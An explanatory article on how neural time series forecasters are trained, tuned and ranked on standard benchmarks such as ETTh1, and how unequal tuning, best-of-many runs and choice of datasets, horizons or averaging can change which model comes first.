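# Hyperparameter tuning, leaderboard rankings and benchmark saturation in neural time series forecasting

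## How neural forecasters are trained, scored and ranked

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time, such as the hourly electricity use of a factory or the daily exchange rate of a currency. Time series forecasting means estimating future values from past ones. Power companies, traffic planners, hospitals and banks use such forecasts. For decades, statisticians made them with compact models such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight than old ones. Since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have published many neural networks for the same task. Many of these are general-purpose forecasters, meant for series from any field rather than a single one such as weather.

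Researchers compare these networks on a small set of public datasets, and papers proposing a new design usually report the lowest errors so far, often by a slight margin. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Model Ranking* that the field often measures progress by marginal gains on leaderboards. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) ask what has truly improved when a model lowers its error by 0.003. A benchmark is saturated when new models bring little or no further improvement on it. The usefulness of a ranking on such a benchmark depends on how its scores are produced, and most scores come from one procedure.

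### From a long series to a test score

ETTh1, one of the standard datasets, contains two years of hourly readings from an electricity transformer in China. Each reading includes the transformer's oil temperature and six measures of its load. Each of these seven series is called a channel.

Experimenters first split the data by date so that the model does not train on data from the period it will have to forecast. *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ETTh1 dataset, used 12 months for training, four for validation and four for testing, out of roughly 24 months of data.

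The experimenter then standardises each channel by subtracting its mean from every value and dividing the result by its standard deviation, normally taking both from the training part. Oil temperature and electrical load, for example, both end up with a typical spread of about 1. Papers report errors on these standardised values, so the errors have no unit. A mean squared error of 0.4 on ETTh1 is about 40% of the variance that the channels had in the training months.

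The experimenter then cuts each part into windows, each containing a stretch of past steps as input and the future steps the model must forecast. The input length, called the lookback window, is often 96 steps, and the forecast length, called the horizon, is usually 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps. On hourly data, that means four days of input and forecasts for the next 4, 8, 14 or 30 days. The window slides forward one step at a time, so a part with N steps yields N − L − T + 1 windows for a lookback L and a horizon T. Four 30-day months of test data hold 2,880 hours, which gives 2,689 windows when L and T are both 96. This count overstates the amount of independent evidence, since neighbouring windows share 191 of their 192 steps. At the 720-step horizon, only four forecasts fit in the four test months without overlapping.

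Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so two runs of the same model with different seeds end with slightly different scores. The network forecasts one batch of training windows at a time, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Deep Time Series Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the defaults of TSLib, the code library that much of this research uses: batches of 32 windows, ten passes through the training data, and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that starts at 0.0001. Researchers usually train a separate network for each dataset and horizon.

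A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers or the lookback window. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one with the lowest error on the validation data. The number of settings tried is the search budget. Wang and colleagues searched over two, three or four layers and internal representations of 16 to 512 numbers. In additional experiments, they also tried lookback windows of 96, 192, 336 and 512 steps.

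Only then does the network forecast the test windows. Two errors summarise the result. With y for a true value, ŷ for its forecast and n for the number of forecast values over all windows, steps and channels, they are:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

Lower is better for both the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE), but the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model misses four values by 1 each, and another gets three exactly right and misses the fourth by 2. Both have an MSE of 1, but the second has half the MAE. Most networks train on MSE, which penalizes rare large misses more heavily than MAE does.

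The test months are as public as the rest of the data. Nothing except the researcher's own discipline keeps them out of the tuning.

### The standard datasets

Most comparisons draw on eight datasets. The sizes below come from *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

| Dataset | Contents | Channels | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
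| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of two transformers, 2016–2018 | 7 each | 17,420 each | 1 hour |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same two transformers | 7 each | 69,680 each | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 customers, 2012–2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Weather | Air temperature, humidity and other indicators, Germany, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
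| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |

A ninth dataset, ILI, holds weekly counts of influenza-like illness in the United States. It has only 966 time steps and needs shorter horizons (24 to 60 weeks), and many authors leave it out.

The four ETT datasets come from only two electricity transformers, in different Chinese counties. Zhou and colleagues gathered the readings and made an hourly and a quarter-hourly version for each transformer to study the effect of the recording interval. The hourly versions have 17,420 time steps and the quarter-hourly versions have 69,680, four times as many. In a plain average over the eight datasets, the two transformers account for half of the score and the 862 freeway sensors for an eighth. A model that suits transformer data therefore gains in four rows of the table.

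The fixed horizons also amount to very different tasks across datasets. A forecast of 720 steps reaches 30 days ahead on Traffic, five days on Weather and nearly two years on Exchange. Exchange rates also lack the daily cycle of road traffic and electricity use. Zeng and colleagues found that repeating the last known value on Exchange gave an MSE of 0.081 at the 96-step horizon, against 0.148 for the best of the elaborate networks in their comparison.

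### From Informer to TimeXer

Those networks were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens and computes, for every pair of tokens, how strongly one should influence the other. This step, called attention, requires a lot of computation on long inputs because the number of pairs grows with the square of the input's length.

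Informer, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, was designed to reduce the computation that attention requires on long sequences. Most earlier methods were designed to forecast 48 steps or fewer. Informer computes full attention only for the small share of tokens where it is far from uniform, which reduces the computation from L² to about L log L for a sequence of length L. It also outputs the whole horizon in one pass, whereas older designs forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in, so errors accumulated. The paper's main table covers five datasets, five horizons and both error measures, for a total of 50 comparisons. Informer had the lowest error in 33, and a variant with ordinary attention had the lowest in 14.

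Much of today's procedure goes back to *Informer*, including the ETT data, the windows that slide by one step, the reporting of both MSE and MAE, and the count of wins in the bottom row of the results table. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also credit it with the horizons now in use, but *Informer*'s horizons ran from 24 to 960 steps, and its weather data came from nearly 1,600 places in the United States. The wider collection of datasets dates from the next transformer, *Autoformer* (Wu et al., 2021), which was tested on six benchmarks from energy, traffic, economics, weather and disease. Wang and colleagues name *Autoformer* as the source of the standard long-term benchmark.

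In 2022 Zeng and colleagues compared this line of work with a much simpler model. Their basic version has one layer and no attention. It predicts each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the lookback window, with the same weights for every channel. DLinear, the variant that later papers adopted, uses a 25-step moving average to separate the trend from the remainder, applies one such layer to each and adds the results. For a lookback of 96 and a horizon of 720, it has about 140,000 weights, compared with 20.7 million for FEDformer, the strongest transformer at the time.

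The best linear variant had lower error than the transformers on nearly every dataset and horizon, mostly by 20 to 50%. On Electricity at horizon 96, DLinear had an MSE of 0.140 against FEDformer's 0.193. On ETTh1, their MSEs were 0.375 and 0.376. Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the input steps at random. On Exchange, this raised the linear model's error by 27% but made almost no difference to the transformers, which suggests that the transformers had not been using the order of the steps. On ETTh1, which has a clear daily cycle, shuffling also raised FEDformer's error sharply.

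In their comparison, Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models a lookback window of 336 past steps and the transformers one of 96, as they state in their appendix. They argued that linear models underfit on short inputs and transformers overfit on long ones. With 96 steps for both, the plain linear model had an MSE of 0.400 on ETTh1 at the shortest horizon, behind FEDformer's 0.376, though it kept a wide lead on Exchange. DLinear therefore matched the transformers of its day, but its margin over them depended partly on the lookback window.

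Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, treat this result as the point at which the field opened up again to many kinds of network. Besides DLinear, five models recur in the comparisons that followed:

- N-BEATS, which is older than Informer, is a stack of simple fully connected blocks; each block forecasts from whatever the blocks before it could not reconstruct, and the final forecast is the sum.
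- PatchTST is a transformer whose tokens are patches, short runs of consecutive values from one channel.
- iTransformer turns the whole lookback window of a channel into a single token, so that attention works between channels and not between moments.
- TimeMixer uses no attention and combines versions of the series at several time scales, from fine to coarse.
- TimeXer has two attention stages, one between the patches of a channel and one between channels.

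These designs differ in whether the forecast for one channel uses the past of other channels. DLinear and PatchTST are channel-independent, meaning they forecast each of the 321 customers in the Electricity dataset from that customer's past alone. iTransformer and TimeXer are channel-dependent, so one customer's past can influence another's forecast. A channel-independent model can't use relationships between channels, but it learns one set of weights from all 321 series, which lowers the risk of fitting accidental correlations.

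Early evidence favored processing channels independently. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced the channel-independent PatchTST, that model had an MSE of 0.367 on Traffic, compared with 0.597 for the channel-mixing FEDformer with the same lookback of 336. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this gap doesn't establish that channel independence is better. *Unlocking the Power of Patch* (2024) reopened the question of whether mixing channels is ineffective.

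### From scores to a ranking

A model tested on eight datasets at four horizons with two error metrics has 64 scores, which authors have to condense to name a winner. An averaged metric is the mean of a model's errors over horizons and datasets. An average rank is the mean of a model's ranks on each dataset, where the best model has rank 1. A win count is the number of cases in which a model has the lowest error.

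These summaries can disagree. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained five of the recurring models on 14 datasets and published the MSE of each model's best run, averaged over the horizons. Their averages and ranks are below, along with win counts calculated from the same figures.

| Model | Averaged MSE | Average rank | Wins out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.794 | 3.43 | 3 |
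| PatchTST | 0.711 | **2.71** | 2 |
| iTransformer | **0.550** | 2.93 | 3 |
| TimeMixer | 0.763 | 2.93 | **4** |
| TimeXer | 0.694 | 3.00 | 2 |

iTransformer has the lowest averaged MSE, PatchTST the best average rank and TimeMixer the most wins. (One of TimeMixer's wins is doubtful: its figures for Electricity repeat those for ETTm2 digit for digit, which looks like a copying slip.) The reason for the split lies in what each summary weighs. An average gives most weight to the datasets with the largest errors. On MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, the five models range from 1.5 to 4.6, while on Electricity they all lie between 0.159 and 0.165, so the first dataset can swamp the second. Ranks have the opposite weakness, since a lead of 0.001 counts for as much as a lead of 2. A win count ignores everything below first place, and that is how DLinear can have the worst average, the worst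 rank and still three wins.

The best-known public ranking is the leaderboard of TSLib, a library that a group at Tsinghua University released in February 2023 as an extension of the Autoformer code. By 2025 the library contained 30 models. Its maintainers offer it as a common testing ground, but *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rankings are in dispute. In March 2024 the maintainers split the long-term leaderboard in two because papers used different lookback windows. According to the project's page, *Time Series Library (TSLib)*, the top three with a fixed lookback of 96 are TimeXer, iTransformer and TimeMixer. When authors may search for the best lookback, the top three are TimeMixer, PatchTST and DLinear. DLinear's place on the second list fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that linear models gain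 most from a longer lookback.

Wang and colleagues' own comparison, which leaves out TimeMixer and TimeXer, shows a similar reversal. With the lookback fixed at 96, iTransformer has the lowest average MSE (0.342), followed by N-BEATS (0.371) and PatchTST (0.373). After a search over lookback windows and other settings, PatchTST leads (0.305), followed by N-BEATS (0.313) and iTransformer (0.317). The search lowered PatchTST's MSE by 0.068, more than five times the gap between first and third place after it.

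## The statistical argument: how tuning and setup can change which model comes first

When tuning changes errors by more than the gap between the leading models, as it did with PatchTST, a model can come first for reasons that have little to do with its design. It may have been tuned more thoroughly than its rivals (unequal tuning). Its authors may have kept the best of several noisy runs, which favours models with more runs (selection). Or they may have chosen the datasets, horizons, metric or averaging method that suit it (free choice of setup).

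Noise changes in size and direction each time someone repeats an experiment, so it averages out over many repetitions. Bias pushes the result the same way every time, so repetition gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Unequal tuning and free choice of setup are biases. Selecting the best run also creates a bias, but only because scores are noisy. If identical runs always gave identical scores, the best of 40 would be no better than the first.

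### Unequal tuning

Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023) observe in *TSPP* that authors have little incentive to reproduce other people's models in their own training setup. This can put the older models at a disadvantage, even when no one acts in bad faith. Someone who has spent months on a new network knows which learning rates suit it, but may copy the rivals' settings from papers that used a different lookback window. The financial study *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) lists uneven tuning effort first among the flaws in published comparisons, because it makes luck in tuning hard to separate from merit in design.

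The range of a hyperparameter search can by itself change a study's conclusion. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When they tuned only the learning rate, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave more accurate classifiers than Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. When they also tuned ε, a constant in that divisor which most people leave at its default, the gap disappeared. Significance tests did not detect this, because they account for the randomness within a search but not for the choice of what to search.

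The wider search arguably changed what was being compared. In a follow-up, Cooper and colleagues used values of Adam's ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². A constant that large is far bigger than the rest of the divisor, so Adam behaves almost exactly like SGD with momentum. But the line between a model and its settings is hard to draw in forecasting too. For example, PatchTST's place on the TSLib leaderboards depends on whether authors may search for the best lookback window.

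Cooper and colleagues' remedy starts from an imaginary demon that can run any permitted search for a time t and show readers only the records it likes. A procedure is safe if the demon can't have it both ways: if it has a way to make readers conclude p, it must have no way to make them conclude not-p. In symbols:

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

Here ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring this about within time t" and B means "the reader concludes". One safe procedure draws K × R settings at random, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof assumes a limit on how far apart two permitted search ranges can lie, so people still have to agree on which ranges are reasonable. The procedure also often ends without a verdict. A looser version accepts a conclusion if a large enough share of resampled groups supports it. With 200 runs per optimiser, 79% of the groups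 supported the conclusion that SGD does not beat Adam, which was enough for a threshold of 75% but not 80%.

In forecasting, the choice of lookback window could easily affect rankings. Madhusudhanan, Jawed and Schmidt-Thieme (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning MLP's for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, trained variants of a simple linear forecaster 4,860 times on each of 20 datasets, with windows from 2 to 300 steps. The best window depended on the dataset, its recording interval and the horizon. Giving every model the same window therefore favours the models that suit it, even though the comparison looks neutral.

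The number of settings tried matters as well. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best validation score for every search budget up to the N settings they actually tried. With F(v) for the share of the N scores that are at most v, and F(v⁻) for the share strictly below v, their estimate for a budget of n is:

E[best of n] = Σ v · (F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ)

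The sum runs over the observed scores, where higher is better, as with accuracy. The calculation needs no further training. A simple linear classifier had higher expected accuracy than a neural network at grading the sentiment of sentences when the budget was ten settings or fewer, but the neural network did better with larger budgets. In a comparison of three ways to represent words, each was the best choice at some budget in the range from under two hours to ten days. Yet of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% gave the number of settings tried and only 8% gave the ranges searched.

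Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased, and derived an unbiased alternative. The original formula assumes that the same score can be drawn twice, so at n = N the draw misses the best of the N scores more than a third of the time and the estimate comes out too low. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) responded in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* by counting how often each of three estimators led to a wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. The two biased estimators did so least often, which suggests that low variance matters more than lack of bias when comparing models.

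Neither an equal number of tries nor equal computing time makes a comparison fair by itself. Twenty tries are more useful in a range of settings that years of use have narrowed than in one nobody has explored, as the 2019 paper acknowledges. Baczek and colleagues instead give each model the same number of computing hours, which allows many more tries for a small linear model than for a large transformer.

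### The best of many noisy runs

Suppose that runs of one model differ only by chance, and that their errors follow a normal distribution. The expected lowest error then falls with the number of runs:

| Runs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations below the mean | 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.51 |

Most of the benefit of tuning comes from the early runs, but later runs still improve a model's chance of ranking first. If two equally good models get 10 and 40 runs, the one with 40 runs has a 40/50, or 80%, chance of producing the lowest error. This holds for any continuous distribution of errors.

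The standard deviation between runs varies widely across datasets. Madhusudhanan and colleagues trained each setting with three seeds and measured its error relative to that of a naive forecast. The selected model had an error of 0.802 with a standard deviation of 0.002 on hourly traffic data, and an error of 7.4 with a standard deviation of 2.2 on Bitcoin data. If these standard deviations are accurate, the best of ten runs would improve on the mean by 0.003 for traffic and 3.4 for Bitcoin. For forecasts of the S&P 500 share index, *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) estimates the effect of reporting the best of 10 to 30 runs at 1 to 3 index points. Tuning multiplies the number of runs to choose from, since each setting can be run with several seeds.

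These figures apply in full when authors choose by test error. When they choose by validation error, as they should, only part of the gain reaches the test data. A run can have a low validation error because its network is better or because it happened to suit the validation months, and only the first advantage carries over. If validation and test errors are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected gain on the test data is r times the figure in the table, in standard deviations of the test error. With r = 0.5, the expected gain is 0.77 for ten tries and 1.08 for forty, so the lead of the model with more tries shrinks from 0.62 standard deviations to 0.31.

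The chosen network does forecast better by this remaining margin, but that isn't evidence of a better design, because the rival would have gained as much from forty tries. On ETTh1, r may also be low, since the four validation months and the four test months fall in different parts of the year.

Further search can even make performance worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, re-examined seven collections of published tuning runs, none of which involved neural time series forecasting. Among searches that had appreciably improved test performance at some point, about 60% ended with a setting that did as well on the test data as any that had ranked first earlier in the search. About 10% ended with a setting that did worse than the one they started from. Small datasets were the most affected.

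### Eight equal models and twenty setups

Tuning and repeated runs concern how a score comes about. An author also decides which scores to show. Imagine eight models that forecast equally well, and 20 independent setups, all of them defensible. Chance alone picks the winner in each setup, so a given model wins any one of them with probability 1/8. The probability that it wins at least one is:

1 − (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 0.93

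On average, 7.4 of the eight models come first in at least one setup, and there is a 53% chance that all eight do. A paper about any such model could include a truthful results table that ranks it first.

An author who may leave out up to three of the eight standard datasets has 93 collections to choose from, and a choice between two metrics and two lookback policies raises that to 372 setups, far more than 20. But these setups overlap heavily, and two collections that share seven datasets will usually have the same winner. This overlap lowers a given model's chance of winning at least one setup. If the 20 setups contained only as much independent variation as five, that chance would drop to 0.49, and about four of the eight models could claim first place. If the setups were perfectly correlated, one model would win them all.

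Even when one model is better than the others, a weaker model can easily come first in some setups. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of winning each setup and each of the other seven has a 10% chance. Over 20 independent setups, each weaker model has an 88% chance of coming first at least once.

How closely rankings agree across setups depends on which choice is changed. In *QuitoBench* (2026), the rankings by MSE and by MAE had a correlation of 0.73. The same model led both, and others moved by up to three places. The disagreement was greater on the air-quality data in *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), where the foundation model Toto ranked last of 12 by root mean squared error but first by the continuous ranked probability score, which scores the whole predicted distribution of outcomes. *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues,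 2026) cites retuning experiments by Brigato and colleagues for the broader claim that a suitable setup can make almost any of eight forecasters the best on an averaged metric.

### What an average rewards

The averaged metric is itself one of these choices. Let s be a rival's error on a dataset and r the proportion by which the new model's error differs from it. Over D datasets, the two averages then differ by:

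(1/D) Σ r · s

A 10% improvement on a dataset with an error of 3.0 thus counts ten times as much as a 10% improvement on one with an error of 0.3. Standardising the data does not remove this imbalance, because some series are much harder to predict than others and some drift far from their training values.

Suppose there are ten datasets, one with large errors and nine with small ones. Model A is 10% worse than model B on the first and 10% better on all the others:

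| | Large-error dataset | Each of the other nine | Plain average | Average rank | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.30 | 0.27 | 0.573 | **1.1** | **0.347** |
| Model B | 3.00 | 0.30 | **0.570** | 1.9 | 0.378 |

B wins on the plain average although A is better on nine datasets out of ten. Average ranks put A first, but they ignore the size of each lead and depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose A beats B on two of three datasets, for average ranks of 1.33 and 1.67. If we add two models that do worse than both on those two datasets but fall between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67. B overtakes A even though neither model's forecasts have changed. The choice of baselines can therefore change the order of the top models.

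The geometric mean, which multiplies the D errors and takes the D-th root, keeps the size of proportional differences and is unaffected by the scale of each dataset. Its weakness is that on a dataset with almost no error, a trivial absolute gain can be a large proportional one. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for foundation models, combines errors from 97 cases by geometric mean and also averages the ranks, as *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes.

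### What repeated runs can repair

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the noise in scores on five tasks from image recognition, language and biology, varying one source at a time. Drawing a different sample of the data changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and repeating the whole hyperparameter search produced about as much as changing the weights. The combined noise was of the same order as the individual improvements that papers had reported on such benchmarks.

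The random seed may matter less in forecasting. In *A Controlled Comparison*, architecture accounted for over 99% of the variance in the results and the seed for almost none. But that share depends on which architectures are compared. Including a few poor ones will raise it without making the two best any easier to tell apart.

Careful authors often tune a model once, train it with several seeds and report the mean. Bouthillier and colleagues showed why this helps less than it seems to. All the runs share the luck of that single search, so their scores are correlated. With k runs, a variance of σ² per run and a correlation of ρ between runs, the variance of the mean is:

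σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ²

As k grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, a hundred runs are about as informative as two independent ones. The measurements were consistent with this. When only the initial weights varied, the runs were equivalent to at most two full repetitions, each with its own search. Also varying the data split and the other random elements, still with a single search, raised this to between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred full repetitions.

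They also simulated the decisions researchers would reach under different rules for comparing models. Comparing one run of each model, with a typical published improvement as the threshold, gave a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements. A better rule is to estimate the probability that model A would beat model B if the entire experiment were repeated, and to choose A only if there is convincing evidence that this probability is well above one half. With 50 repetitions, that rule gave a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the improvements.

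Forecasters cannot adopt all of Bouthillier and colleagues' method because it assumes independent examples that can be reshuffled into new training and test sets. Reshuffling a time series would put future data into the training set. The usual alternative is to move the cut-off date and test again, but a two-year series such as ETTh1 is too short to do this many times.

### Scores can shift while rankings hold

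Tuning on test data biases scores, but it need not change the ranking if every model is tuned the same way. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language classifiers to measure the effect of this practice. They compared eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, giving 40 entries, and tried 30 settings per search. When every architecture could be tuned on the test data, all the scores rose by similar amounts, only 2 of the 40 entries overtook a competitor, and the winner did not change on any benchmark. When only one architecture had this advantage over its rivals, 18 of the 40 overtook a competitor.

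Earlier work that they summarise supports the same conclusion. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new images, but the models ranked in the same order.

This is the best argument against reading too much into the calculations above, though it may not transfer to forecasting. Rankings hold when the gaps between models are large compared with the noise. In Fregonara and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the top and bottom architectures were three percentage points apart, while repeated runs of one architecture had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The two swaps they observed were between neighbouring architectures whose scores differed by less than the noise. Leading forecasting models are often that close. The study also left out regression, the prediction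 of numerical values, which includes forecasting. Fregonara and colleagues note that overfitting may be more severe in regression.

### What more test data would settle

Sampling noise shrinks as test data grow. If forecasts are independent, quadrupling their number halves the standard error. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with random subsets of a large collection. In subsets of 10 to 40 series, the models' score ranges overlapped widely and their ranking was unstable. The ranking stabilized as the subsets grew.

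Sampling error shrinks more slowly when test windows overlap. At the 720-step horizon, ETTh1 has 2,161 test windows if the first inputs can include data from the validation months, but only four non-overlapping forecasts. A standard error that treats all the windows as independent could be too small by a factor of about 20. Adding customers or sensors from the same months helps less than adding months, because the same heatwave or holiday affects them all. Reducing seed noise takes more training runs, however long the test period is.

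More test data does not reduce the effect of unequal tuning. If a rival has the wrong learning rate, a longer test only gives stronger evidence that the badly tuned version is worse. Free choice of setup can also still change which model comes first. In the example of eight equal models, more data would narrow the winner's margin, but every setup would still have a winner. Where two setups measure different things, such as typical errors and rare large ones, more data can make their disagreement clearer.

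Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, found such a disagreement in the records of a marketplace for technical repair work. Their company's own method takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum. For the market's total sales, it came second of 19, and no other method was significantly better. For 1,887 individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. With the same 19 methods and dates at both levels, it still fell from second to 17th. The significance test for total sales pooled 126 forecast errors, while the one for individual customers pooled 66,068, enough to make almost any difference significant. The extra data established that other methods forecast individual customers better, but they don't settle whether the company should rank its methods by customer or by total.

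## Experiments that retune every model in the same way

Calculations like these describe how tuning and choice of setup could change a ranking. Testing their effect in practice requires tuning the published models under one protocol and checking whether their order holds. Brigato and colleagues did this in a preprint of February 2025, with five models, 14 datasets and more than 3,500 trained networks. The journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, covers eight models from the most active families of architecture, with about 5,000 networks trained in the hyperparameter searches alone. In both versions, they conclude that slight changes to the experimental setup or the metric can move the supposed best model out of first place. The detailed figures below are from the five-model preprint.

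### One search for all five models

The five models were DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer. For each model on each dataset, Brigato and colleagues tried 40 combinations of four hyperparameters: the lookback window (96, 192, 336 or 720 steps), the learning rate (four values from 0.00001 to 0.01), the number of layers (one to four) and the size of the internal representations (16 to 512 numbers). They then trained the best combination with three seeds at each of the four usual horizons. The published total is consistent with using one search for all four horizons of a dataset, which would take 2,800 networks for the searches and 840 for the final runs. Separate searches for each horizon would have taken 11,200 networks for the searches alone.

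Seven of the datasets are standard: the four ETT datasets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange. Traffic is not included. The other seven come from the Unified Time Series Dataset, and most are far longer. They include two sets of brain recordings (MotorImagery and TDBrain), air quality in Beijing, benzene concentrations, Australian rainfall and pedestrian counts. To save computing time, the experimenters moved the window forward 100 steps at a time on these series.

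The search explored some models more thoroughly than others, even though it was nominally the same for all of them. The full grid has 384 combinations, so 40 tries cover about a tenth of it. TimeMixer needed so much memory that the experimenters cut its grid to 192 combinations. They considered this harmless because the smaller grid still contains all the settings that TimeMixer's creators had found best. DLinear has no layers to stack and no internal representation to widen, so it has only 16 combinations of lookback and learning rate, fewer than the 40 tries allowed. The experimenters set the patch length of PatchTST and TimeXer by hand, usually to one day, instead of tuning it.

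### Retuning brings the newer models closer together

To check their work, Brigato and colleagues compared their scores with those in the papers that introduced the models. The retuned scores below are means over three seeds, and the ETT column averages the four ETT datasets.

| Model | ETT, original paper | ETT, retuned | Weather, original paper | Weather, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.370 | 0.378 | 0.246 | 0.244 |
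| PatchTST | 0.338 | **0.336** | **0.225** | 0.225 |
| iTransformer | 0.383 | 0.344 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
| TimeMixer | **0.333** | 0.349 | 0.241 | 0.231 |
| TimeXer | 0.363 | 0.346 | 0.241 | **0.224** |

The setups differ slightly, so small discrepancies mean little, but the gaps between the four newer models clearly shrink after retuning. The range of their scores falls from 0.050 to 0.013 on ETT and from 0.033 to 0.015 on Weather. The order on ETT also changes, with iTransformer rising from last to second and TimeMixer dropping from first to fourth. The lookback window probably explains much of iTransformer's gain, since its published scores used 96 past steps and the shared search allowed up to 720.

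DLinear gained nothing on ETT and stayed behind, but it improved on Weather at the 96-step horizon. The search lowered its MSE there by 15%, from 0.198 with the usual default settings to 0.168. Earlier papers that tuned DLinear reported a drop of about 10%, from 0.196 to 0.176.

A gain of this size is large compared with the gaps between models. The tuned iTransformer has an MSE of 0.164 on the same task. A paper that compared it with an untuned DLinear would report a lead of 0.034, but tuning DLinear too would remove almost nine-tenths of that lead. PatchTST, at 0.146, would lose part of its lead over DLinear but keep a solid advantage.

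Random variation is smaller than either effect. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* reports that PatchTST's error on this task varied by about 0.0024 between seeds. That is roughly a tenth of its lead over the tuned DLinear, but more than its 0.0017 lead over TimeXer.

### Dropping one dataset or one horizon

Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer has an MSE of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. These figures leave out TimeMixer, which had a failed training run. Most of iTransformer's lead comes from MotorImagery, where its error is 1.69 and the other models' errors are between 3.6 and 4.6. Without that dataset, the four averages are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, in the same order. If we also use each model's best seed instead of the mean, TimeXer ranks first, with 0.473 against iTransformer's 0.477.

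Leaving out MotorImagery, however, removes one of only two datasets on which Brigato and colleagues saw substantial differences between the models, and they urge the field to look for more datasets of this kind. The other dataset is BenzeneConcentration, where PatchTST's error is about a third higher than DLinear's or TimeMixer's. Those errors are all around 0.01, so BenzeneConcentration has almost no effect on the averaged metric, and MotorImagery determines the ranking.

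The choice of horizons can have a similar effect. Brigato and colleagues removed one horizon at a time on six datasets and got three different winners. The same thing happens if one recalculates the averages from their published scores for the four ETT datasets, Weather and Exchange, again without TimeMixer:

| Horizons included | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
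| All four | 0.422 | 0.384 | 0.386 | **0.384** |
| Without 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.437 | **0.435** |
| Without 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.418 | **0.417** |
| Without 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.371 | 0.360 |
| Without 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | **0.318** | 0.323 |

With all four horizons, TimeXer leads PatchTST by only 0.0004. Without the 720-step horizon, iTransformer leads by 0.005. These models are nearly tied, so a change of leader among them is less surprising than DLinear's jump from a distant last place to a clear first.

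DLinear moves up from last place when the 336-step horizon is dropped because of a single dataset, Exchange. At 336 steps on Exchange, DLinear has an MSE of 2.21, compared with 0.89 to 1.15 for the other three models. That score is more than a fifth of the sum of its 24 errors. At 720 steps DLinear is far better than the others, with 0.57 against 1.46 to 1.64. Dropping the 336-step horizon therefore removes its worst result and keeps its best. Dropping Exchange as well puts DLinear back in last place and PatchTST in the lead.

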